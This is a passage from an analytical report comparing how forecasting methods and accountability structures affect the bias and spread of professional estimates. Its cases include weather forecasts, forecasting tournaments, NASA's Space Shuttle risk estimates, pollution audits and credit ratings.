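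Bickel and colleagues compared the company with the public weather service, using forecasts for 734 weather stations. Average error in the table is the average forecast chance of rain minus how often it rained, in percentage points.

| | Weather service, next day | Weather Channel, next day | Weather service, three days ahead | Weather Channel, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, October–March | −1.7 | +3.2 | −5.0 | −2.0 |
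| Average error, April–September | −3.0 | +0.6 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Skill, October–March | 47% | 42% | 33% | 27% |
| Skill, April–September | 36% | 33% | 22% | 20% |

In forecasts made three days ahead, the public service was more than twice as biased as the company, but it was more skilful because it was better at telling wet days from dry ones. Some of its bias arises because it usually doesn't display a chance of rain below 20%, and the researchers counted a blank as zero.

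The public service also had an advantage in western states, where its forecasts covered earlier hours of the day and so had shorter lead times. But in the Northeast, where both covered the same hours, its skill scores were still 11–25% higher than the company's in the colder months. The ranking may not hold everywhere. *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997) compared about a year of public and media forecasts for Oklahoma City and found no clear winner.

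The Weather Channel's forecasts for eight and nine days ahead were worse than quoting the average frequency of rain. So were the forecasts for seven to 14 days ahead from CustomWeather, another private company in the comparison. Its founder told the researchers that the data for those days were poor and that the method needed improvement. Both companies published these forecasts despite competing for customers. Customers could see every day whether it had rained, but few would have kept the records needed to notice the problem.

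### Method, incentives and the two parts of the score

Better methods may mainly improve resolution, while incentives may mainly affect calibration. Telling wet days from dry ones requires information about the atmosphere, which even an honest forecaster may lack. Calibration requires only a record of past forecasts and a willingness to correct for the errors it shows. Bickel and colleagues point out that users could recalibrate the forecasts from the published results, which would make even the worst long-range forecasts slightly better than forecasting the average frequency.

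The weather data partly support this division. For the public service, resolution added about ten times as much to skill as calibration error took away. Resolution fell at longer lead times, when less information was available, while calibration hardly changed. The company's rule against 50% forecasts, which it adopted because of how it thought users would react, made its forecasts less reliable even though it did not lack information.

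But methods can also damage calibration, as the editing program did with low chances of rain. Rounding has a similar effect. Bickel and colleagues found that adding five points to the public service's middle-range next-day forecasts would have improved them, as if chances between 40% and 50% had all been rounded down to 40%.

Incentives can also destroy resolution. In Gujarat, auditors put most chimney readings just below the legal limit, so dirty factories looked much like clean ones. Adding a constant to every reading would have corrected the average, but the corrected figures wouldn't have shown which factories polluted most. A recalibrated forecast is useful only if the original numbers distinguish high risks from low ones.

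Unlike Gujarat's auditors and most of the estimators in other fields, weather forecasters gain little from a low number. Their record is therefore strong evidence that better methods and quick feedback improve estimates when nobody profits from an error, but it doesn't show how much they would help when somebody does. Banks short of capital, for example, underreported their risk in the financial crisis despite daily feedback and penalties.

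### When accountability improves judgment

Psychologists have studied accountability more directly by telling some people, but not others, that they will have to justify their judgments. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that, for accountability to improve judgment, people need to expect, before they decide, that they will answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know. They must also feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. He said most other forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

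An earlier experiment shows why these conditions matter. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their opinions on four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some believed their answers were anonymous. Others expected to explain their opinions to another participant, who was liberal, conservative or of unknown views. Half of each group wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions, and the other half did so afterwards.

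People who knew the other participant's views moved their own views closer to that person's. Those who didn't know thought in more complex and self-critical ways if they wrote down their thoughts before taking a position. People who had already taken a position mostly thought of ways to defend it.

This suggests that an estimator who knows what a reviewer wants to hear may simply say it, and that one who has already published a figure will look for reasons to keep it. But the experiment measured how people reasoned about political opinions, which have no correct answer to measure bias against.

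Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite two studies in which accountability improved the calibration of probability estimates, and others in which it led people to put more money into failing projects, pay attention to irrelevant details or become too cautious. Accountability can affect professionals too. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which accountable staff from advertising agencies sometimes emphasised information that was acceptable to the people they felt they had to answer to, rather than the most accurate information.

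*Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (Lu, Miazek and Bocian, 2025) reports experiments comparing accountability with a simple debiasing method. The self-interest bias is people's tendency to think better of someone whose unfair behaviour benefits them. In the first experiment, participants did a typing task and learned that they had made nearly twice as many mistakes as another person. A "decider" then divided a £1 penalty between the two. Some participants lost the larger share, which was fair, while others unfairly lost only 25p. Participants who had first read about the bias and how to avoid it did not judge the unfair decider too kindly.

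Asking people to justify their judgments did not reduce the bias in three further experiments with 2,239 participants. This is only weak evidence that method works better than accountability. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the accountability lacked outside scrutiny and consequences. The instructions also came close to giving participants the right answer, because participants had to confirm that judgments should depend on fairness rather than personal interest. A final experiment combined instruction with accountability and found no evidence that the combination reduced the bias, so instruction may not reliably reduce it.

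### Judging the process or the outcome

Organisations can hold forecasters accountable for how they reach a forecast (process accountability) or for whether it proves accurate (outcome accountability). American intelligence agencies have mostly used process accountability. Their 2007 standards required analysts to describe their sources, express uncertainty properly and consider alternatives, and treated accuracy as something managers could judge only afterwards, if at all.

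Tetlock and Mellers describe problems with judging analysts by their outcomes and with judging them by their process. Judging outcomes can punish people for bad luck, and a correct warning may look wrong because somebody acted on it and prevented the harm. People can also manipulate the results they are judged on. When managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose every year, they changed the dates of shipments to produce steady growth. Analysts could raise their average score by forecasting more easy questions, or argue that a failed forecast was "just off on timing". Judging the process, however, can become a ritual in which analysts work on looking rigorous and reviewers with the same outlook approve each other's work.

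Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared the two in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people made forecasts on up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. They could update their forecasts until each question closed. About a third worked alone and the rest in teams.

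Before the tournament, participants took a 90-minute course that included reference class forecasting. Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned them to one of three scoring systems. Outcome forecasters received Brier scores and rankings. Process forecasters received a monthly score out of 100. Half of it reflected habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and linking to sources, and the other half came from trained raters who judged how useful their explanations were. A third group received both kinds of score, weighted equally.

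The tournament used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5. The table shows the scores of each group's averaged forecasts. The last column gives the probability a forecaster would have to assign to the correct answer on every yes-or-no question to get the same score.

| Group | Brier score | Equivalent probability on the correct answer |
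|---|---|---|
| Judged by outcome | 0.277 | 63% |
| Judged by both | 0.297 | 61% |
| Judged by process | 0.330 | 59% |
| Judged by outcome, without the training | 0.269 | 63% |
| Separate comparison: judged by outcome | 0.282 | 62% |
| Separate comparison: not accountable | 0.411 | 55% |

Outcome accountability produced clearly better forecasts than process accountability (p < 0.001), but the difference was only about four percentage points on the correct answer. For individual forecasters the gap was smaller, and on another measure of accuracy it could have been due to chance. The two groups did equally well on early questions, and the outcome group did better on later ones. People judged by outcome may have been freer to experiment and drop strategies that didn't work. Individuals judged by both did about as well as those judged by outcome alone.

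The much larger gap between accountable and unaccountable forecasters is less trustworthy. The unaccountable forecasters had read about the tournament in the media, faced fewer entry requirements, and received neither training nor feedback on their forecasts. The paper describes assignment to this group as random in one place and not random in another. Differences between the people in each group, or learning from feedback, could therefore explain part of the gap.

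Lack of training is a less likely explanation, because outcome forecasters without training did as well as those with it. That result also counts against the idea that method matters most, although the same kind of training had improved accuracy in earlier years of the tournament. Averaging many people's forecasts may hide a benefit to individuals, because some of their errors cancel out. Chang and colleagues didn't split overall scores into calibration and resolution, so their results can't show which of the two improved under accountability.

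Process accountability did have one advantage, which was that it made forecasters' explanations more persuasive. Explanations by process forecasters led readers to change their own forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for outcome forecasters. Of all the changes readers made, 85% improved their accuracy. But process forecasters' explanations were no more informative, since the average improvement per change was no larger than with explanations by outcome forecasters.

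### Simple and complex tasks

Process accountability seems to work better when a good procedure leads reliably to the right answer. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that it improved judgments more than outcome accountability in simple tasks, where people could weigh each clue separately, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on another. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2023) found no benefit from making people justify their process.

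Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine experiments, including the forecasting tournament, and found no significant overall difference in performance between outcome and process accountability. Outcome accountability was better by about half a standard deviation in the six experiments with complex tasks, and process accountability was better by about one standard deviation in the three with simple tasks.

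These averages should be read with caution because results varied widely within both groups of experiments. The grouping also depends on ratings by two nursing researchers, who classed a product-design exercise as simple and a sales negotiation as complex. Sharon and colleagues list identical participant numbers for two unrelated experiments, which suggests a data error.

If the pattern is right, outcome accountability should suit estimates of rare accidents best, because they are complex. But reviewers usually have no outcomes to score and must judge the reasoning instead. The tournament suggests that people judged on their reasoning learn to explain themselves more persuasively, and a reviewer could easily mistake a more persuasive explanation for a better estimate.

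## NASA's estimates of the risk of losing a Space Shuttle

Researchers had enough outcomes to score the tournament's forecasters within a year. NASA had far fewer when it estimated the risk of losing a Space Shuttle. The Shuttle flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011, and two of them killed everyone on board, Challenger in 1986, on the 25th flight, and Columbia in 2003. Before Challenger, NASA's managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. There were too few flights to show which group was right, so anyone judging the estimates had to examine how each group had reached its figure.

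### How probabilistic risk assessment works

To estimate the chance of an accident that has rarely or never happened, probabilistic risk assessment combines the chances of the smaller failures that could cause it. Analysts often draw a fault tree, with the accident at the top and the events that could lead to it below. They break each event down until they reach parts for which they have test results or other records.

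Suppose a rocket explodes if its engine fails or if a joint in its casing leaks, and the joint leaks only if a main seal and a back-up seal both fail. Where either event is enough, analysts add the probabilities, which is accurate as long as they are small. Where both events are necessary, they multiply:

P(explosion) ≈ P(engine fails) + P(main seal fails) × P(back-up fails, if the main seal has failed)

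If the engine fails once in 1,000 flights and each seal independently fails once in 100, the joint leaks once in 10,000 flights and the total risk is about 1 in 900. But cold weather might stiffen both seals at once. If the back-up seal fails in half the cases where the main seal fails, the joint leaks once in 200 flights and the total risk is about 1 in 170. A fault tree can therefore greatly underestimate the risk if analysts overlook a shared cause, and it leaves out any failure that nobody has thought of.

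The method existed before the Shuttle flew. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) describes a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors as its first modern, full-scale use. That study estimated the risk of a reactor core melting at 1 in 20,000 per year. Commercial reactors worldwide have since had three such accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, about four times the predicted rate. Two of the three happened in ways the study had not covered, although only one of the three reactors was American.

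### Why NASA gave up the method

NASA had tried an early form of risk assessment in the 1960s, while preparing to land astronauts on the Moon. According to Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (2021), the analysis gave the Apollo programme less than a 5% chance of success. NASA's administrator feared that the numbers "could do irreparable harm" and ended the work. Apollo then landed six crews on the Moon without losing anyone in space, which seemed to discredit the analysis.

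Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, attribute the pessimistic estimate to its inputs. To be safe, the analysts had assumed high failure rates for the parts, and the overestimates compounded. Suppose a mission needs 1,000 parts to work and each one fails once in 10,000 missions. The mission will succeed 90% of the time. If the analysts assume three failures in 1,000 for each part, the calculated chance of success falls to 5%. Jones's explanation is that Apollo's engineers knew how dangerous the mission was and worked obsessively to make it safer. Both explanations may be true, but either way, an overly pessimistic estimate discredited the method for the programme that followed.

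For the Shuttle, NASA relied mainly on a list of parts whose failure could be critical, which had 2,369 entries before the Challenger accident. The list graded each failure by severity but not by likelihood, so managers could not use it to work out the total risk or decide which parts to improve first.

Managers also had a reason to prefer low risk estimates. Apollo had strong support in Congress, but the Shuttle's funding was often in doubt. Jones (2019), in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering*, quotes a NASA employee who had to argue that the Shuttle would be cheap, and who felt that saying the wrong thing could get the programme cancelled.

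### The estimates before Challenger

Most of the early estimates concern the two solid-fuel boosters that help the Shuttle lift off. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, collected several of them and described the gap between managers' and engineers' estimates in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. Jones and the Los Angeles Times article *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed* (1986) report others.

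| Source | Event | Estimated chance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's managers | Loss of a Shuttle | 1 in 100,000 | Engineering judgment |
| NASA's working engineers | Loss of a Shuttle | About 1 in 100 | Engineering judgment |
| Contractor's study for NASA | Booster failure | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | NASA's judgment, in place of a historical rate of about 1 in 40 |
| Air Force review of that study | Booster failure | About 1 in 100 | Record of past rockets |
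| Range safety officer | Failure of one solid rocket | 1 in 25, or 1 in 50 for mature designs | 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights |
| Panel from NASA and two government departments | Booster failure | 1 in 1,000 | Record of 1,903 launches |

Benjamin and colleagues also list a figure of 1 in 35 from an outside analyst, Weatherwax.

The managers' figure seems to have begun as a target. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told Congress that the agency used judgment rather than calculation to reach a "design objective" of one failure in 100,000 uses. NASA argued in a safety document that the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because the Shuttle carried people. Feynman asked whether this meant the chance was close to 1 or ought to be.

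Engineers also disagreed with each other about the risk of a main engine failure. The manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers 1 in 300, and an independent engineer who advised NASA 1 or 2 in 100. NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000. The independent engineer gave the highest figure, which fits the idea that having a stake in the Shuttle lowered people's estimates, but four informal guesses aren't enough to prove that it did.

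Outsiders reviewed the boosters because NASA planned to launch two plutonium-powered spacecraft, and the White House had to approve any launch carrying radioactive material. Reviewers for the Air Force complained that the contractor had collected failure data, then disregarded it and used risk levels chosen "apparently per sponsor direction". The panel from NASA, the Pentagon and the Energy Department also challenged NASA's figure several times. One member said the panel "couldn't stretch the historical data" as far as 1 in 100,000. The panel's own risk estimate was still much lower than the range safety officer's record would suggest. The panel may have had good reasons, such as better parts, or it may have moved towards NASA's number, as international forecasters seem to do with governments' budget forecasts.

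NASA and the panel still disagreed when Challenger exploded. Challenger carried no plutonium, so NASA could launch it without anyone outside the agency accepting an estimate of the risk to its crew.

NASA had also commissioned a few small probabilistic studies of the Shuttle. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that NASA required the analysts to use its own experts' opinions as data. Those experts had estimated the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000 without any formal analysis, so the studies estimated the risk of losing a Shuttle at one in several thousand. As with the two teams at the credit rating agency, the result depended on who chose the inputs.

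### What 24 successful flights could show

NASA's managers pointed to the Shuttle's successes as evidence that it was safe. If each flight has a probability *p* of ending in a loss, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For the 24 flights before Challenger, this gives:

| True risk per flight | Chance of 24 successes in a row |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8% |
| 1 in 35 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
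| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |

Statisticians commonly rule out a value of *p* if it would make the observed result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)^24 equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 12%, so 24 successes rule out only risks greater than about 1 in 8. For *n* flights without a loss, this limit is approximately 3/*n*, so NASA would have needed about 300,000 such flights to show that the risk was below 1 in 100,000. That would have taken 5,000 years at 60 flights a year, the rate NASA once promised.

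Someone who initially thought the managers and the engineers equally likely to be right should have given the managers a 56% chance of being right after 24 successful flights. The loss of the 25th flight would then have moved the odds to nearly 800 to 1 in favour of the engineers. One accident was therefore enough to refute an extreme estimate. The full record of 25 flights did little to separate the more plausible estimates, favouring 1 in 35 over 1 in 100 by less than 2 to 1.

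Near misses are more common than accidents, so they can provide more evidence about risk. On flights before Challenger's last, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals, called O-rings, in the boosters' joints. Suppose gas erodes a seal on one flight in five and burns through it in one of every 20 such cases. The risk of a burn-through is then 1 in 100 per flight. Data from 24 flights are enough to estimate roughly how often erosion occurs, but not how often it leads to a burn-through. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a later analysis which found that the Shuttle's near misses could have pointed to a much higher risk before the accident.

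NASA officials claimed that the O-rings had "a safety factor of three". Erosion on one flight had reached a third of a ring's radius, and in an experiment a ring had failed only when cut three times as deep. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. He argued that such a bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was designed not to crack at all. Nobody understood why the erosion varied between flights, so nobody could predict how deep it would be on the next one.

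### Outside panels and new estimates after Challenger

According to Jones, NASA's chief engineer still thought after the accident that the real risk was about 1 in 100,000. But the agency redesigned the boosters, created a safety office that reported to the administrator, and reviewed its list of critical parts, which grew to 4,686 entries.

At the presidential commission's request, the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, set up a panel to audit NASA's risk work and report directly to NASA's administrator. The panel found that NASA relied too much on qualitative judgments, and it recommended probabilistic risk assessment, according to *Space Shuttle* (1996), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Many at NASA resisted because they thought a full assessment would cost too much and its probabilities were too subjective.

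The plutonium aboard the Galileo spacecraft again led to a risk estimate. To get approval for the launch, NASA had to pay for an independent assessment, which put the median risk of losing the Shuttle at 1 in 78. In 1995, outside consultants made the first attempt to estimate the risk for a whole mission and put it between 1 in 76 and 1 in 230.

When shuttle flights resumed in 1988, NASA officials put the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 50, according to The New York Times (2005). The estimate then fell to 1 in 145, 1 in 161 and, in 1998, 1 in 254, before rising to 1 in 123 in the early 2000s.

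Some of the fall in the estimates was probably justified, because NASA had made the Shuttle safer. But the lowest estimate came in 1998, two years after NASA's administrator asked the agency's own experts to take over the assessments from outside consultants. In-house analysts may have been more optimistic, or the 1998 study may have left out more ways the Shuttle could fail, since Benjamin and colleagues describe it as limited in scope. Around the same time, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam insulation on the Shuttle's fuel tank. More debris then hit the spacecraft during launch, and NASA later estimated that the total risk had risen by about 80%.

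In the early 1990s, an outside study of the tiles that protected the Shuttle from heat found that 15% of them accounted for 85% of the risk from tile failure. Part of that risk came from insulation breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the tiles. Different NASA centres managed the tank and the tiles, which made the connection easier to miss. In 2003, foam insulation from the tank broke a panel on the front of Columbia's wing, and the spacecraft disintegrated on its return. The study did not predict this exact accident, because it covered tiles rather than wing panels, but NASA could have learned from it that loose foam was dangerous.

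### Independent engineering authority after Columbia

The board that investigated Columbia concluded that NASA had never fixed the organisational problems behind Challenger. The earlier commission had wanted independent oversight of safety, but NASA's programmes still funded the safety staff who checked them. The Columbia board called for a technical authority and a safety organisation, both independent of the Shuttle programme. Jones reports that NASA found this independence hard to put into practice. Outside reviewers whose comments SpaceRef published thought that NASA had concentrated on the specific repairs the board required and missed the problems in how it made decisions.

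The Shuttle was still losing foam before its July 2006 launch, and NASA's own rating of that risk was "probable/catastrophic", which technically meant that the Shuttle should not fly. NASASpaceflight's *NASA balancing the risk matrix* (2006) reports that managers decided to launch anyway, despite documented protests. People who disagreed could record their objections, but they could not stop the flight. The crew returned safely, but this is weak evidence that the managers were right, because a safe return was likely even if the risk was unacceptably high.

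NASA did come to use probabilistic risk assessment in such decisions. *Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process* describes how the agency first used it to compare possible upgrades and later to support reviews of whether a Shuttle was ready to fly.

### NASA's recalculation of the early risk

Near the end of the programme, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's latest risk model to estimate the risk of losing the Shuttle on earlier flights. The risk was about 1 in 12 on the first flight and 1 in 10 by the time of Challenger. It hardly changed over the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. It fell by about 40% after Challenger and 35% after Columbia, and almost tenfold over the whole programme. On these figures, even the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 had been ten times too low.

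NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68. With so few losses, the average risk could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. The recalculation implies more than two losses. At a risk of 1 in 10, the first 25 flights would have produced 2.5 losses on average, and the other 110 would have added 1.1 even at a risk of only 1 in 100. If the expected number of losses was 3.6, the chance of two or fewer was about 30%, so NASA may have been lucky. The model may also overstate the early risk, since its makers knew which failures had destroyed two Shuttles.

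### Method, independence and the accidents

NASA could have seen that its managers' figure was wrong by using an existing method. The range safety officer had counted past failures, much as reference class forecasting does. He thought a solid rocket might fail slightly less than once in 100 flights if its parts were chosen and inspected with special care. The Shuttle had two solid rockets, so at that rate its boosters alone would have failed about once in 50 flights. NASA adopted the same figure for the whole Shuttle in 1988.

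A detailed fault tree would also have helped, but less than it might seem in hindsight. Benjamin and colleagues removed the lessons of the two accidents from NASA's final model and found that it would have understated the risk before Challenger about fivefold. If the true risk was 1 in 10, the model's estimate would have been 1 in 50, which is too low but 2,000 times the managers' figure. The real error would probably have been larger, because the model still included what NASA had learned from its other flights. Cross and Vesely found in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new rockets in general fail more often in their early flights than such assessments predict, because the assessments usually describe a mature design.

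The contractor's study is the best evidence that independence mattered, because the Air Force's reviewers and NASA worked from the same record of booster failures, yet NASA's figure was 10 to 100 times lower. But NASA's own engineers also got closer to the truth, which suggests that the agency lacked a way for their knowledge to change the official figure more than it lacked the knowledge itself.

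Feynman found a better arrangement for the Shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested the software as a hostile customer would, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as very serious. He did not see the gradual lowering of standards that he had seen with the boosters and engines. However, software is easier to check, because a team can run it thousands of times without losing a rocket.

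The accidents affected which estimates NASA accepted more than what it could have known. Estimates near 1 in 100 existed before Challenger, but NASA's leaders dismissed them until that accident killed seven people. The effect also seems to have faded, since NASA's official estimate of the risk fell to a fifth of its 1988 level during ten years without another loss.

The Shuttle programme alone isn't enough to tell how much each cause contributed, because NASA changed the boosters, the safety organisation and the way it estimated risk within a few years of Challenger, and no other agency flew the same vehicle under different rules. The later flights don't settle which official estimate was best either. NASA lost one Shuttle in the 110 flights from 1988 onwards. A constant risk of 1 in 50 per flight would have given a 35% chance of losing no more than one, and a constant risk of 1 in 254 would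 have given a 35% chance of losing at least one.

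## What the eight cases have in common and where they differ

NASA changed its method and its oversight at the same time, so the Shuttle's record does not show which change had which effect. Comparing other fields, which changed fewer things at once, makes the effects easier to separate.

The table gives the main comparison in each field. The causal evidence is strong if a lottery decided who worked under which rules, and medium if researchers could hold most other things constant. It is weak if several things changed at once or there were too few outcomes.

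| Field | Was a method available? | What changed | Bias | Spread | Accountability structure | When the truth was known | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport costs | Yes | Britain: uplifts tied to funding. Norway: outside estimates and a new method | Britain: overrun of 38%, then 5%. Norway: 13% over budget, then 11% under | Norway: 22%, then 17%. Britain: about 40% afterwards | Gatekeeping, with review in Norway | After years | Weak |
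| Government budgets | Yes, largely unchanged | Independent councils | Total errors fell; in France, clearly only for spending | Not separated from bias | Review | After one to three years | Medium |
| Pollution audits | Yes, unchanged | Who chose, paid and checked the auditor | About 70% smaller | Not reported | Review, later with a bonus for accuracy | Within days, if someone measured again | Strong |
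| Banks' trading losses | Yes, several | How badly each bank needed capital | Risk understated by roughly 20% after a large fall in equity | Not measured | Capital penalty for exceptions | The next day | Medium |
| Credit ratings | Yes | Issuers began paying S&P (1974); agencies became easier to sue (2010) | More generous after 1974, stricter after 2010 | Not measured | Payment by issuers; liability | After years | Medium for payment, weak for liability |
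| Clinical trials | Yes | Whether the company reported to the FDA or a journal | Journals overstated benefits by about a third for older drugs and a fifth for newer ones | Not measured | Gatekeeping with review | When the trial ended, for anyone with the data | Medium |
| Weather | Yes, and improving | Computer models and measurements | Public rain forecasts 2 to 6 points too low; no earlier figure | Skill rose two and three days ahead | Published scores | The next day | Medium |
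| Shuttle losses | Yes | New method, outside panels and a safety office | Official risk rose from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50, then fell to 1 in 254 | Too few flights to tell | Review; gatekeeping for plutonium launches | After five years, with the first loss | Weak |

There is much less evidence on spread than on bias, and researchers sometimes overlooked the figures they had. Odeck and colleagues found no gain in accuracy in Norway because they looked only at the size of the average error. If we combine the average error with the spread, the typical error fell from about 25% of the budget before the reform to about 20% after it, a modest improvement.

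### Same method, different rules

In three fields, the same organisations gave different answers depending on whom they had to satisfy. Audit firms in Gujarat reported more pollution at factories that had not chosen them than at factories that had. Drug companies gave the FDA less flattering results than those published in journals. At a rating agency, the team that dealt with investment banks made more optimistic assumptions than the team that didn't, although both used the same model. The lack of a method cannot explain these differences, because each organisation had shown it could produce the less flattering figure.

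The differences varied in size. In Gujarat, auditors at ordinary factories hid about two-thirds of violations. At the rating agency, the losses that a top-rated tranche had to withstand differed by only about 5% between the two teams' assumptions. That comparison probably understates the agency's bias, because both teams worked for the same employer.

Method alone is therefore not enough to prevent bias when the estimator gains from an error. NASA's early probabilistic studies failed in the same way, because the agency supplied its own optimistic figure for the boosters. Reference class forecasting did not improve the estimates for the 23.6-billion-kroner Danish project that Themsen studied.

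A method also helps only if people use it. In 2005 the American Planning Association, a professional body, urged planners to add reference class forecasting to their usual techniques. According to Park, it was still not widely used in the United States by 2021. British planners used it because the Treasury required it.

### How much error accountability can remove

An official figure can be wrong because it ignores the best estimate available, or because that estimate is itself wrong. For a risk, the total error is the product of the two:

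true risk / official risk = (true risk / best available estimate) × (best available estimate / official risk)

Before Challenger, NASA's managers put the risk of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000, and its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. NASA's later recalculation gave 1 in 10, so the official estimate was 10,000 times too low by that figure. Better accountability could have made managers accept the engineers' figure, which would have removed a factor of 1,000 from the error. Correcting the remaining factor of 10 required knowledge the engineers did not have. The recalculation is uncertain, but the example shows that an honest estimate can still be far too low.

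In Gujarat, by contrast, accountability could remove nearly all the error. Auditors used the same technology and standardised procedures as the colleges that checked them, so an honest auditor would have got an accurate reading. This is one reason to expect similar rules to help less elsewhere, especially with forecasts of events that nobody can measure in advance.

Accountability alone can therefore be enough if estimators already have a good figure or can easily get one. Credit ratings fit this, since ratings of simple companies seem to have improved after agencies became easier to sue, while ratings of complex companies did not. The British projects before 2003 in which private investors overran by only 1% may also fit, although there were only 11 of these. Entrepreneurs are a counterexample, because they remain overconfident even though they bear their own losses.

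### Better forecasts without new rules

Weather forecasting is the clearest case of improvement from method. Forecasters got better computer models and measurements, and their forecasts for two and three days ahead became more skilful without any new penalty or power of refusal.

This counts against the view that accountability matters more than method for every kind of error. It is weaker evidence about bias, because public forecasters had little to gain from a wrong number, and most of their remaining error came from not knowing which days would be wet, which no rule could have fixed.

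Some methods for estimating costs may also reduce spread. Cantarelli and colleagues describe simulations by Bordley in which combining a reference class with an ordinary forecasting model produced smaller errors and less variance than either did alone.

Two sets of experiments compared method and accountability directly, and their results conflict. In the forecasting tournament, people judged by their accuracy did as well without training as with it. In the experiments on self-interest, instruction reduced bias but asking people for justification did not. The results may differ because only the forecasters faced real scores and rankings.

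### Reforms that changed both

Flyvbjerg's claim that method and accountability "must go hand in hand" is too strong as a general rule. Gujarat's auditors improved without a change in method, and weather forecasters improved with hardly any change in accountability.

The claim is more convincing for difficult forecasts made under pressure, but the evidence is indirect. Britain introduced its forecasting method and its funding condition at about the same time. Norway introduced probabilistic estimates together with outside consultants. Public registration of American heart trials coincided with closer supervision by their funder. In each case, the results are consistent with both changes being necessary, but also with only one being necessary.

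Sweden provides the closest available evidence of how a method similar to Norway's performs without outside review. Its transport agencies' cost ranges turned out too narrow, but other differences between the two countries could also explain this.

Researchers would need four groups to test the claim properly: one with neither the method nor accountability, one with only the method, one with only accountability, and one with both. None of the eight fields provides such a comparison for professional estimates. The tournament had accountable forecasters with and without training, and unaccountable forecasters without training, but no unaccountable forecasters with training.

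### Fast feedback

Three of the cases count against the idea that bias depends mainly on how soon the truth becomes known. Banks learned their trading results every day, yet those short of capital understated their risks in the financial crisis. Governments learned within a year or so that their growth forecasts had been too high, and kept making the same mistake. In Gujarat, a second team could measure a chimney again within days, but this did not affect the bias until someone sent a second team.

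Fast feedback is not necessary either. The FDA can correct a company's analysis without waiting to see how millions of patients fare, and Norwegian consultants can question a budget years before a road opens.

Fast feedback still helps estimators who want to be right, such as weather forecasters. It also makes accountability easier to apply, because a penalty can follow soon after the error.

### Review, gatekeeping and liability

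Independent review has the best evidence of the three accountability structures. That evidence includes the only randomised trial of professional estimates, in Gujarat, although the trial also changed auditors' pay. Studies with weaker designs, of fiscal councils in 55 countries and of inspections of foreign audit firms, found effects in the same direction. Odeck and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that constant pressure from Norway's national auditor may explain why road overruns there averaged only about 10%, compared with 50–100% in some international studies.

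Review does much less when nobody has to act on it. Edinburgh's tram promoter had an independent report that called its allowance weak, but the report could not stop the project. Medical journals published only 23 of 58 letters pointing out that articles had broken the journals' own reporting rules.

Gatekeeping comes second. Drug companies followed their original plans in what they submitted to the FDA, which could refuse to approve a drug, but often departed from them in journal articles. However, the FDA also reviews the raw data, so the comparison cannot show how much the power of refusal adds. Countries waiting to join the euro provide the closest thing to a test of gatekeeping alone. Their budget forecasts were not over-optimistic while existing members could still refuse them entry, even though their growth forecasts were. The power of refusal probably matters less when estimators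 know that the gatekeeper rarely uses it, as with Sweden's transport projects.

The evidence is weakest for liability. Studies differ on whether ratings became more accurate or only stricter after an American law made rating agencies easier to sue. The same law introduced yearly reviews by the regulator, which makes the effect of liability hard to isolate. Liability could still be effective, because its strictest form was never tested. Agencies avoided it by refusing to let issuers name them as experts.

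The ranking reflects the quality of the evidence rather than the size of the effects. Norway combined review, gatekeeping and a new method, while the FDA has review, gatekeeping and better data than journal editors have. Neither case can show which of these factors had the largest effect.

### Conditions that recur

Bias tends to be larger when the estimator chooses and pays the checker. S&P's ratings rose when issuers began to pay for them, and Gujarat's auditors became more accurate when factories stopped choosing and paying them. In Norway, the finance ministry picks the consultants, not the agency that wants to build. But independent selection isn't always necessary, since foreign companies' audits improved after their auditors were inspected, even though the companies still chose them.

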